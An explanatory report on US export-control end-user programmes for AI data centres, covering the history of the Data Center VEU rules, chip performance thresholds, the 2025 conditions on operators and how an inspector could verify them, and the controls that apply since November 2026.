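# Verifying that AI data centres comply with export-control end-user programmes

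## What an end-user programme is, and what remains of the one for data centres

Under an end-user programme, a government approves a foreign company in advance to receive goods that would otherwise need an export licence for each sale, and attaches conditions to the approval. The United States has run one since 2007, called Validated End-User (VEU), which began with factories in China and India. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, extended VEU to data centres that house the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. BIS rewrote the extension in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rewrite, and formally rescinded the rewrite on 19 November 2026.

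Checking compliance means comparing how an operator (the company that runs the data centre) uses its chips and deals with its tenants (the customers who use its computing power) against the terms on which it got the chips. Those terms depend on how the approval came about and which version of the rules applied at the time.

### How approval of a site replaces a licence

BIS publishes its rules as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They include the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a classification number. An exporter looks up the number and the destination, then has to consider who will receive the goods and how they will be used. If these factors together require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, describes the goods and the parties, and cannot ship until BIS agrees. Sending the goods on from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), or handing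 them to someone else in the same country (a "transfer (in-country)"), can require a separate licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announces in advance whether it will tend to approve or deny certain licence applications. For instance, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.

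Licensing of this kind suits occasional sales, but a data centre that buys chips by the thousand over several years would have to wait for a separate decision on each order. Under the VEU programme, the government approves the buyer rather than each sale. Any exporter can then fill that company's orders for listed items at once, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program FAQs*.

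Section 748.15 of the EAR sets out the procedure for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* reproduces the section as it stood in November 2024. Either the future recipient or an exporter acting on its behalf can apply, and the request lists the items wanted by classification number. For data centres, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule that created the data-centre version, also asked for a list of current and potential customers, an account of any dealings with organisations on US restricted-party lists, and plans for physical and computer security. One of these documents, the technology control plan, had to describe how much computing power each end use required. The host country's government would also need to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology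 would stay in safe and secure use.

The request then goes to the End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The committee considers the company's record under US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources. Diversion means that goods, or the use of them, end up with someone the government did not approve. The committee also considers whether the company agrees to on-site reviews by US officials, and how good the host country's export controls are. A refusal does the applicant little formal harm, since it creates no new licence requirement and the company can still apply for ordinary licences.

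If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter granting VEU status. The letter lists the items that exporters may send and the conditions, which BIS tailors to the risk. One example BIS gave in the October 2024 rule was a commitment not to provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. That condition went further than the general law of the time. BIS had held since January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to a law firm's alert, Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that no exporter could lawfully have shipped to it. Through conditions on VEU status, BIS could restrict an operator's choice of customers without changing that position for everyone else.

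In the last step, BIS adds the company to a public list, Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR, which gives the items each validated end-user may receive and the destinations where it may receive them. A data centre can take delivery once its name and locations appear there, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a note on the 2024 rule by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the tailored conditions are in the letter, so an outsider who wants to judge compliance with them will usually have to ask the operator or BIS for a copy.

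Even for an approved operator, the exporter must obtain a certification from the operator about end use and compliance with the programme before the first shipment. The two must also agree in writing when the exporter will give notice of shipments, and each notice must list the shipment's contents and their classification numbers. Both sides must keep these notices. An inspector can later compare the exporter's copies with the operator's inventory, which is a better test than checking the inventory alone because the exporter has no obvious reason to hide where its goods went.

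The operator may use the goods only at its own facility in an authorised destination. It may move them within the country only to another approved location of its own, and it needs separate authorisation to send them abroad. BIS treats the application as a continuing statement of fact, so the operator must promptly report any material change to those facts, even while the committee is still considering the application. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the operator's status, in whole or in part.

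If an item no longer needs a licence for the place where it is located, or becomes eligible for a licence exception, the programme's conditions on that item no longer apply. The operator is still responsible for earlier violations, and BIS can still review the old records. Someone who finds a breach of a VEU condition therefore has to establish that the item still needed a licence on the day of the breach.

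### Advanced chips, processing performance and Country Group D:5

The relevant goods are advanced chips that meet the control thresholds of entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, and computers containing them, which entry 4A090 covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave these entries most of their present form. The suffix ".z" on some other entries marks products, such as certain servers with encryption functions, that fall under those entries but match the performance of goods in 3A090 or 4A090.

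The main threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. In a multiply-accumulate operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI workloads consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each of them as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds normally include the doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the published trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

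The Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). On 16-bit numbers it runs at about half the speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, and its TPP is the same (989.5 × 16). TPP includes the bit length so that a chip does not get a higher figure merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter, easier numbers.

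Nvidia's data sheet also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which the chip reaches only with sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations in which some of the numbers are zero. The EAR counts the speed without this shortcut. Using the advertised figure would give a TPP of about 31,700 and wrongly place the H200 above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in its January 2026 rule for chips eligible for case-by-case review.

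A chip falls under paragraph a of entry 3A090, the strictest part, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under paragraph a if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. BIS added this second test to cover small, dense chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. TPP adds up across a facility, so 1,000 H200s have a TPP of about 15.8 million.

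The rules depend on the destination as well as the chip. The EAR sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 consists of those under a US arms embargo. China is the most important member for AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in the group. Macau is not, so BIS usually names it separately. Two related groups are D:1, for countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4, for those that raise concerns about missile technology. D:4 includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of AI chips.

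Many of the rules depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, not only on where the goods are located. Under those rules, a data centre in Malaysia counts as a Chinese buyer if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

### From factories to data centres

The 2012 edition of the regulations limited the original programme to civil uses in China and India (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2012), though by November 2024 BIS also allowed military uses in India. The programme's best-known members were chip factories. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (BIS, 2025) removed Intel's Dalian company and the Chinese chip-making subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the list, with 120 days' notice.

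BIS first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, mainly with China in mind. A year later it extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including a number of states with which the United States wanted to do business. To give data centres in those states another way to obtain the chips, BIS introduced Data Center VEU, which took effect on 2 October 2024. It approves specific data centres, whereas the older programme, which BIS renamed "General VEU", approves an end user for a country. Data Center VEU was available wherever advanced chips needed a licence, except in D:5 countries, and covered nearly anything on the Commerce Control List that a data centre needs, other than military items.

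The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this version little more than three months after it took effect. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country. This made pre-approval far more valuable, and BIS split it into two types. Universal status (UVEU) gave a company headquartered in the United States or a close ally a single approval to build in many countries. National status (NVEU) was open to more companies but covered only named locations. A new annex, Supplement No. 10 to part 748, set out the detailed conditions for both.

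The AI Diffusion Rule became part of the regulations when it took effect on 13 January 2025, but nobody had to comply with it before 15 May 2025. The compliance date for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 was 15 January 2026. A law firm's summary on JD Supra (2025) describes these paragraphs as baseline security obligations.

None of these obligations ever took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement did not amend the regulation, however. Section 748.15 and Supplements No. 7 to 10 were all still in part 748, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, on 17 July 2026, and the Bureau's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* was still in the code in late August.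 That summer the code still contained a full set of data-centre conditions, and nothing in the text indicated that BIS had said it would not enforce them.

The announcement did not restore the October 2024 version, which BIS had overwritten in January 2025. For 22 months after that, the only data-centre programme in the regulations was one that BIS either had not yet begun to enforce or had said it would not enforce. The uncertainty also spread to other controls. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the same announcement created a loophole through which Chinese-owned companies outside China could buy advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance at the end of May 2026 meant to close it.

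The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule. BIS published the new rule on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. In it, BIS noted that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". The new rule also imposed controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies and on chip sales to five countries. Morrison Foerster say that it rescinded "most" of the 2025 rule, and they name two parts that remain: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

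In the November 2026 rule, BIS also replaces the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", which earlier rules used, with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". A footnote explains that BIS did this pursuant to an executive order. Only the vocabulary has changed. An "advanced SI semiconductor" does not have to power a superintelligent machine, and the items under the new controls are still classified as 3A090 and 4A090.

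### Whether section 748.15 still covers data centres

It is unclear whether a data centre can still obtain VEU status. BIS may have restored the October 2024 version when it rescinded the January 2025 rewrite, or it may have removed data centres from section 748.15 altogether, leaving only the older programme for China and India.

BIS's description of its own action suggests that it restored the original Data Center VEU programme. In November 2026 it said it was rescinding regulatory changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had created Data Center VEU in a separate rule three months before that one, and in January 2025 it spoke only of "updating" the programme. Rescinding the update should therefore leave the original in place. But rescinding a rule does not automatically restore the earlier text of the code. BIS has to give instructions for each section, and those instructions can restore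 the old text, delete it or replace it. BIS amended Part 748 in November, which is consistent with any of the three. Two pieces of the 2025 rule survived, which also suggests that BIS went through the changes one at a time, so its general description is weak evidence about any particular section.

Gayed (2026) takes the opposite view in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article in an investment newsletter. He says he read all 30 pages of the rule, and he lists the Data Center VEU framework among the things BIS removed from section 748.15. I would not put much weight on this, because elsewhere in the article he describes the deletion as one of VEU "caps" and of the "cap structure". Those caps, which limited how much computing power an approved company could place abroad, were added in January 2025, and BIS could have removed them while keeping the programme. He also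 treats Data Center VEU as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it predates.

BIS's website can mislead on this point, because the copy of section 748.15 in its interactive edition of the EAR is labelled as the current regulation but contains the October 2024 text. The page was last updated on 1 November 2024, according to the same label. That was before the January 2025 rewrite, so the page cannot show what BIS did in November 2026. The amending instructions for part 748, at 91 FR 74970 to 74999 in the Federal Register, do show this, as does any copy of the code that incorporates them.

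The difference matters most to operators that are not American. If the October 2024 version is back, it applies in every country outside D:5 where advanced chips need a licence. Those are now the D:1 and D:4 countries, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to which BIS extended the requirement in November. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent need no such licence in those five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. If the data-centre version is gone, an operator in any of these places has to rely on ordinary licences, and a checker has to look for the conditions in each licence. UVEU and NVEU status are almost certainly gone in either case, because the AI Diffusion Rule introduced both.

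A company that calls its data centre a validated end-user should be able to produce its approval letter and point to its entry in Supplement No. 7. The letter's date shows which version of section 748.15 the approval was granted under.

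## What the data-centre programme asked of operators

BIS never enforced the detailed conditions it wrote for AI data centres in January 2025, so failing to meet them was not in itself a violation. They still matter because they are the fullest published statement of what a regulator might ask of an AI data centre, and because BIS has since required some of the same things. In January 2026, when it eased its policy on some chip sales to China and Macau, BIS required buyers to screen their customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Applicants also had to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

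The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the 2025 conditions in the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10. An inspector could check some of them on site, for example by confirming where the chips are. Others depend on documents, and a few of the most important depend largely on what the operator chooses to disclose.

### What an applicant had to disclose

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required every applicant, including chip factories, to give its addresses, ownership and subsidiaries, the items it wanted and their performance figures, and the place where it would use them. Someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement on its letterhead, promising to obey the end-use limits, keep records and allow on-site reviews by US officials.

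A data-centre applicant also had to explain why it needed each controlled item and describe any business with the governments or armed forces of D:5 countries or Macau. It had to describe the physical and computer security at every site and say which staff could get in. Its information security plan had to cover logging, incident response and, for cloud providers, how tenants identify themselves to the system. The applicant also had to name its network service providers and explain how it would keep certain Chinese equipment out of its supply chain.

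The October 2024 version asked every data-centre applicant for a list of current and potential customers. In January 2025 BIS limited this requirement to NVEUs, the companies seeking approval one country at a time, and excused them where the law forbade disclosure or in similarly exceptional circumstances. Someone checking a UVEU might therefore have had no customer list in the application to start from. NVEU applicants also had to explain how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested timing signals sent to nearby secure servers.

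The applicant was the owner of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that one company may own the chips while others own the building, guard it, or manage the software. An owner that could not vouch for every condition had to name the other companies and obtain written assurances from them. If a separate company operated the chips, it needed its own VEU status. So the file on a single data centre could include papers from a landlord and a security contractor, and a checker should ask for those too.

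BIS committed not to add requirements beyond those in Supplement No. 10 when it granted a UVEU application. It could add requirements for an NVEU, depending on the risks of the location, so the approval letter is more important for NVEUs.

### What an inspector could measure

Paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 limited how much of its computing power a UVEU could place abroad. The limits refer to a list of 19 places: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. (The country list in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) leaves out Australia, so anyone calculating from that summary would get some shares wrong.)

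A UVEU could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American UVEU also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. These percentages were shares of the combined TPP of all the chips in the strictest category, 3A090.a, that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

Suppose an American operator owns 100,000 Nvidia H200s, or about 1.58 billion TPP. It keeps 55,000 of them in the United States, 25,000 in Germany and Japan, 9,000 in Malaysia, 6,000 in Brazil and 5,000 in India. The operator has 45% of its computing power outside the United States and 20% outside the listed countries, both within the caps. But its 9% share in Malaysia exceeds the 7% cap for a single country.

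With the chips spread differently, the same operator could fail either of the other caps instead:

| Where the operator keeps its computing power abroad | Outside the US (limit 50%) | Outside the listed countries (limit 25%) | Most in one unlisted country (limit 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia 9%, Brazil 6%, India 5%; Germany and Japan 25% | 45% | 20% | 9%, fails |
| Malaysia, Brazil, India and Thailand 6.5% each; Germany and Japan 19% | 45% | 26%, fails | 6.5% |
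| Malaysia, Brazil and India 5% each; Germany and Japan 40% | 55%, fails | 15% | 5% |

In the first case, the operator could comply by moving 2,000 chips from Malaysia to India, which would leave exactly 7% in each. It could also keep all 9,000 chips in Malaysia and buy 28,572 more H200s for its American sites, since 9,000 is just under 7% of the new total of 128,572. An inspector therefore cannot tell whether the operator is within the cap from even a complete count of the chips in Malaysia, without a reliable count of the chips the whole corporate group owns worldwide.

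Counting chips is also not enough if the chip models differ. If the operator had 7,000 chips in Malaysia, each with twice the TPP of an H200, and 93,000 H200s elsewhere, Malaysia would have 7% of the chips but about 13% of the computing power (14,000 out of 107,000 in H200 equivalents).

The wording of the caps leaves some room for argument. BIS said that a UVEU could not "transfer or install" more than the permitted share. If an operator scraps old chips in the United States, the foreign share of its total rises without any transfer or installation. It is unclear whether that would have been a breach. BIS also tied the 50% cap to the dates of the half-yearly chip reports, so an American operator might have exceeded it between reports and come back under it by the next one. BIS gave no measuring date for the other two caps.

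NVEUs had a fixed allowance for each country instead of a percentage. It started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H200s, and was to reach 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000. The allowance capped the total computing power a company had installed in that country under the programme, not new deliveries. It is easier to check than the percentages because an inspector needs to count chips in only one country.

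BIS also barred approved companies from handing advanced chips, or computers containing them, to anyone located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The ban also covered people working for parties on several US restricted lists, employees of D:5 governments, and people who posed a high risk of helping diversion. An inspector can discover that chips are missing by comparing serial numbers with delivery records. Finding out who has them is harder, and if the recipient is a shell company, the inspector must also trace its owners.

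A UVEU could move chips between approved countries, but had to tell BIS 60 days before doing so. It also had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre. BIS could check both notice periods by comparing the dates on the notices with those on the shipping papers.

Some of the physical security conditions are the simplest of all to check. BIS allowed no windows in server areas. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or perimeter sensors with a response time of 15 minutes, and an inspector can set off an alarm and time the response. BIS also required compliance with three sections of the Defense Department's building standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, along with hardware and software to detect tampering. Someone with the right training could test these on site.

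### What documents could support

Under paragraph 1, operators needed a record of meeting security standards, obeying US export controls and respecting human rights, or a "credible plan" to do so. A new company could qualify on its plans, but a checker would have no past conduct to compare them with.

The ownership conditions covered the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. BIS borrowed the US government's test for contractors who handle classified information, which is whether a foreign interest could control or influence the company. For data centres, BIS was concerned about influence from D:5 countries or Macau. It added checks on the company's financial health, the backgrounds of its managers and owners, and any history of unauthorised technology transfer. Share registers, loan agreements and board minutes are the obvious evidence.

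The operator also had to report every stake or loan from a D:5 or Macau company, or from anyone on the main US restricted lists. BIS exempted investments of up to 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies whose shares trade mainly on a stock exchange in a listed country. For an operator worth $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of the company. Public companies often do not know who holds stakes that small, because brokers and funds hold shares on behalf of clients, so even an honest report could have been incomplete.

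Paragraph 3 required the operator to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or on equipment that the US telecommunications regulator lists as a security risk. Purchase records and a network inventory would support this, and an inspector could open some racks to check the inventory. BIS also required every approved company to follow the US Treasury's limits on outbound investment as if it were American.

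BIS required computer security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's existing scheme for approving the cloud services that its agencies use. Security also had to be consistent with nine named controls from NIST 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP draws on. One of the nine requires tests in which people try to get past the building's physical defences. Another requires guards at entrances at all hours, so an operator that chose sensors for the perimeter would still have needed guards at the doors.

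An accredited private assessor had to attest to all this every year. Large cloud companies already hold FedRAMP High approvals, but each covers a defined system, often one that the company built for American government customers. A checker should look at which sites and systems a certificate covers, because an approval for servers in Virginia would not show that a data centre in Malaysia met the standard.

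Paragraph 15 set further security duties, including following the recommendations in the NSA guide *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The operator had to keep logs of how customers used its systems, including outside interfaces and tools for adjusting models. These logs could also be useful evidence about other conditions, though the operator produces and stores them itself.

The chips also had to be secure on their way to the data centre. The operator and the chip supplier had to agree a shipment security plan, use vetted carriers and record each change of custody. On delivery, the operator had to inspect the goods and check them against the inventory, and it had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS. An inspector could compare the carriers' custody records with the exporter's shipment notices.

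American export filings could have provided another record. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a bulletin for exporters, the filing system had separate codes for shipments under the two kinds of approval, C76 for UVEUs and C77 for NVEUs. But the system records exports from the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia would normally not appear in it.

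Operators had to wipe and dispose of chips at the end of their lives in a way that others could verify. Chips lost to damage, failure or resale no longer counted towards an NVEU's cap, so an operator could have made room for another chip by writing off one that still worked. A destruction certificate with serial numbers is better evidence than an entry in the operator's own accounts, and better still if the recycler has no connection with the operator.

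Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. The operator had to exclude people on US sanctions lists, former employees of parties on those lists or the Entity List (BIS's list of restricted organisations), and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau. If someone had worked for a private company from one of those places, the operator had to do extra vetting of their continuing ties. BIS set no time limit, so the exclusion might have covered a technician who had served as a conscript in the Russian army twenty years earlier.

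A checker can compare the door system's list of people with unescorted access against the vetting files and the sanctions lists. Employment history is harder to check, because the record often starts from the applicant's CV. Someone who wanted to hide a former employer would leave it out, and the file might still look complete.

### What rested on the operator's word

The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to review applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria" when it launched the data-centre programme in 2024, but several of the conditions that followed were hard to verify.

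Among other things, the programme asked operators to state that the company, its parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional capacities had no ties to military or military-intelligence end users. Ties included joint activities and research agreements. A checker can look for contracts, shared patents and papers with co-authors from military institutes, and finding even one could disprove the statement. Finding none proves much less, particularly for a group with thousands of employees.

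To verify compliance with the limits on AI models, a checker first has to know which models they covered. They applied to models under a new control-list entry, 4E091, which started with models trained using 10^26 or more computational operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025) explain that BIS exempted models whose weights are publicly available. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.) It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The boundary could therefore move whenever someone released a better open model, and a checker would need to know which open model was best on the day in question. Morrison Foerster report that BIS removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, which leaves these limits without a definition of the models they cover.

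Without BIS's permission, an approved company could not train a covered model outside the listed countries or rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside them. It could fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further, if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. For a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 10^26.

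A checker can use the number of chips to estimate roughly how much computing a site could do. At full speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and would take 117 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the chips average 40% of full speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they would take nearly ten months. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years. But BIS banned training "in whole or in part", so a small site could break the rule by doing a share of a run that spanned several data centres.

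BIS did allow tenants to rent computing power for inference, which means running an already trained model. It said it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector who sees only that servers are busy cannot tell which is happening and would have to rely on the operator's logs or the tenant's explanation.

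The weights of a covered model could stay in a listed country. They could also go to a facility elsewhere, outside D:5 countries and Macau, if a company headquartered in a listed country owned or operated the facility and it met the security and staffing conditions. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. An inspector can examine those devices, but this would not reveal a second copy stored elsewhere. BIS exempted intentional publication, so the company could still have released the weights publicly.

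To make model weights harder to steal, BIS required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that reached them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and closely reviewed. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, which someone could extract in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. That is far slower than home broadband, so many ordinary interfaces would have needed the stricter treatment. A tester can measure the rate on an interface that the operator discloses, but this doesn't show whether there are undisclosed ones.

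The ban on certain uses was probably the hardest condition to check. The operator had to ensure that nobody used its controlled goods for the weapons-related and other activities that US export law already restricts, or to support military and intelligence bodies from D:5 countries or Macau. It also had to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection.

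Customer contracts and identity checks show who the tenants are, or say they are, but not what they compute. A face-recognition system's work on the chips could look much the same whether it serves an airport or a secret police force. The operator may not know the difference either, especially if it has promised tenants not to inspect their data. A checker could usually establish at most that the operator asked sensible questions and acted on the answers.

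### Whether the conditions were worth the burden

BIS echoed industry's complaints in its May 2025 announcement, saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulatory requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

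Much in Supplement No. 10 supports that complaint. It refers to at least ten outside standards, lists and regulations, most of which the US government wrote for its own agencies and contractors. A company in Brazil or India would have had to learn them all. The building and staffing requirements were also the same for every approved data centre, whether it trained the most advanced models or only ran small ones for local businesses.

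In the preamble to the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the conditions by arguing that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if approved companies ran such models securely. On that view, a data centre with tens of thousands of chips needs strong protection whatever it is running now, because its owner could use it for something else later.

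Supporters could also point to what companies got in return. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presented the 2024 version as a way to reduce the licensing burden. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* describes how that burden had grown for companies building data centres with US technology in many countries. Under the 2025 rule, BIS planned to decide on complete UVEU applications within 30 days.

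Approval would also have let operators obtain far more chips. Under ordinary licences, each country outside the list, apart from D:5 countries and Macau, would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. BIS could have doubled this for governments that gave security assurances. One NVEU could have had more than six times the basic amount in a single country by 2027, and its chips would not have counted against the country's allowance. The extra chips might have justified a lot of guards and paperwork for a large operator, but a small one would have had most of the same costs and much less use for the chips.

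*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a separate defence of the caps on chip access. It describes them as an admission that officials cannot police every data centre. The rule would instead have reduced the surplus computing power around the world that might eventually reach China. This is a reasonable argument for caps, since they limit the damage when other checks fail. But inspection is still needed, because the percentage caps work only if BIS knows how many chips each company owns and where they are.

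## What binds operators since November 2026

To find out which export-control conditions an AI data centre must meet today, a checker needs to know where it is, where its owner is headquartered, how its chips got there and who uses them. The data centre's location and its owner's headquarters determine whether new chips need a licence. The paperwork for chips already on site shows what the operator agreed to in return for them. The users matter because BIS now requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

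### Finding the conditions for a particular site

The table shows when a new delivery of advanced chips needs a licence. It follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the November 2026 rule and Morrison Foerster's account of it. If the owner has an ultimate parent, the table uses the parent's headquarters.

| Where the site is | Headquarters in the US | Headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Headquarters anywhere else |
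|---|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| D:1 or D:4 country, such as the UAE | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No licence, if the exporter files reports | Licence | Licence |
| Other foreign country, such as Germany | No licence | Licence | No licence |

A licence exception may cover some shipments that would otherwise need a licence. A site's tenants can make a licence necessary even where the table shows no licence requirement.

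The checker next goes through the chips already on site batch by batch, because the data centre may have bought different batches on different terms. The shipping papers should give a licence number, the symbol of a licence exception, a reference to VEU status, or the letters NLR ("no licence required"). If there was a licence, the checker needs a copy to see its conditions.

Suppose a Malaysian company received 1,000 H200s in Malaysia in September 2026 and ordered 1,000 more in December. BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for the September chips, so they probably came without conditions. The December chips need a licence, which may include several conditions. If the company later sells the September chips to another Malaysian company, that sale will need a licence too, because the new requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments into them.

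Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a conditional 30-day grace period. It runs until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of a post by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

An operator whose chips are subject to different conditions should be able to show which tenant used which servers. If it can't, a checker should assume that every tenant had access to the chips with the strictest conditions.

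### The new control on serving Chinese companies

BIS put the control on data-centre customers in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. In practice this mostly means Chinese companies. BIS decides applications case by case.

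The licence covers supplying the chips. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export, although AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule that way. The control applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a data centre in the United States that buys its chips domestically.

"Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. An exporter therefore gains little by not asking who a data centre's customers are, particularly if the operator's website names clients in Shenzhen. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and their direct and indirect owners.

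The control covers indirect as well as direct access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller in Dubai. BIS also applies it to computing power provided "to or for" such a company. That probably includes computing power that a Singapore contractor uses to train a model for a client in Beijing.

The control applies to the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explain that this "de minimis" allowance is unavailable here when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A server maker then can't avoid the rule by building a covered American chip into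 an expensive foreign machine.

An operator can also need a licence long after delivery. Under the EAR, changing how an item is used counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays where it is. If a data centre starts providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence. This applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the chips second-hand.

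The operator might cross the threshold by signing a new tenant or letting an existing one expand. It might also do so without changing anything, if a Chinese group buys one of its tenants. Checking customers only at the start of a three-year contract is therefore not enough.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three linked sites that each provide 300 H200s to Chinese tenants has to count all 900.

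A checker can ask for network diagrams and see whether the job-scheduling software can send one customer's work to more than one site. Some cases will be marginal, such as two sites that balance workloads but keep separate data. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. This would also make that computing power easier to count.

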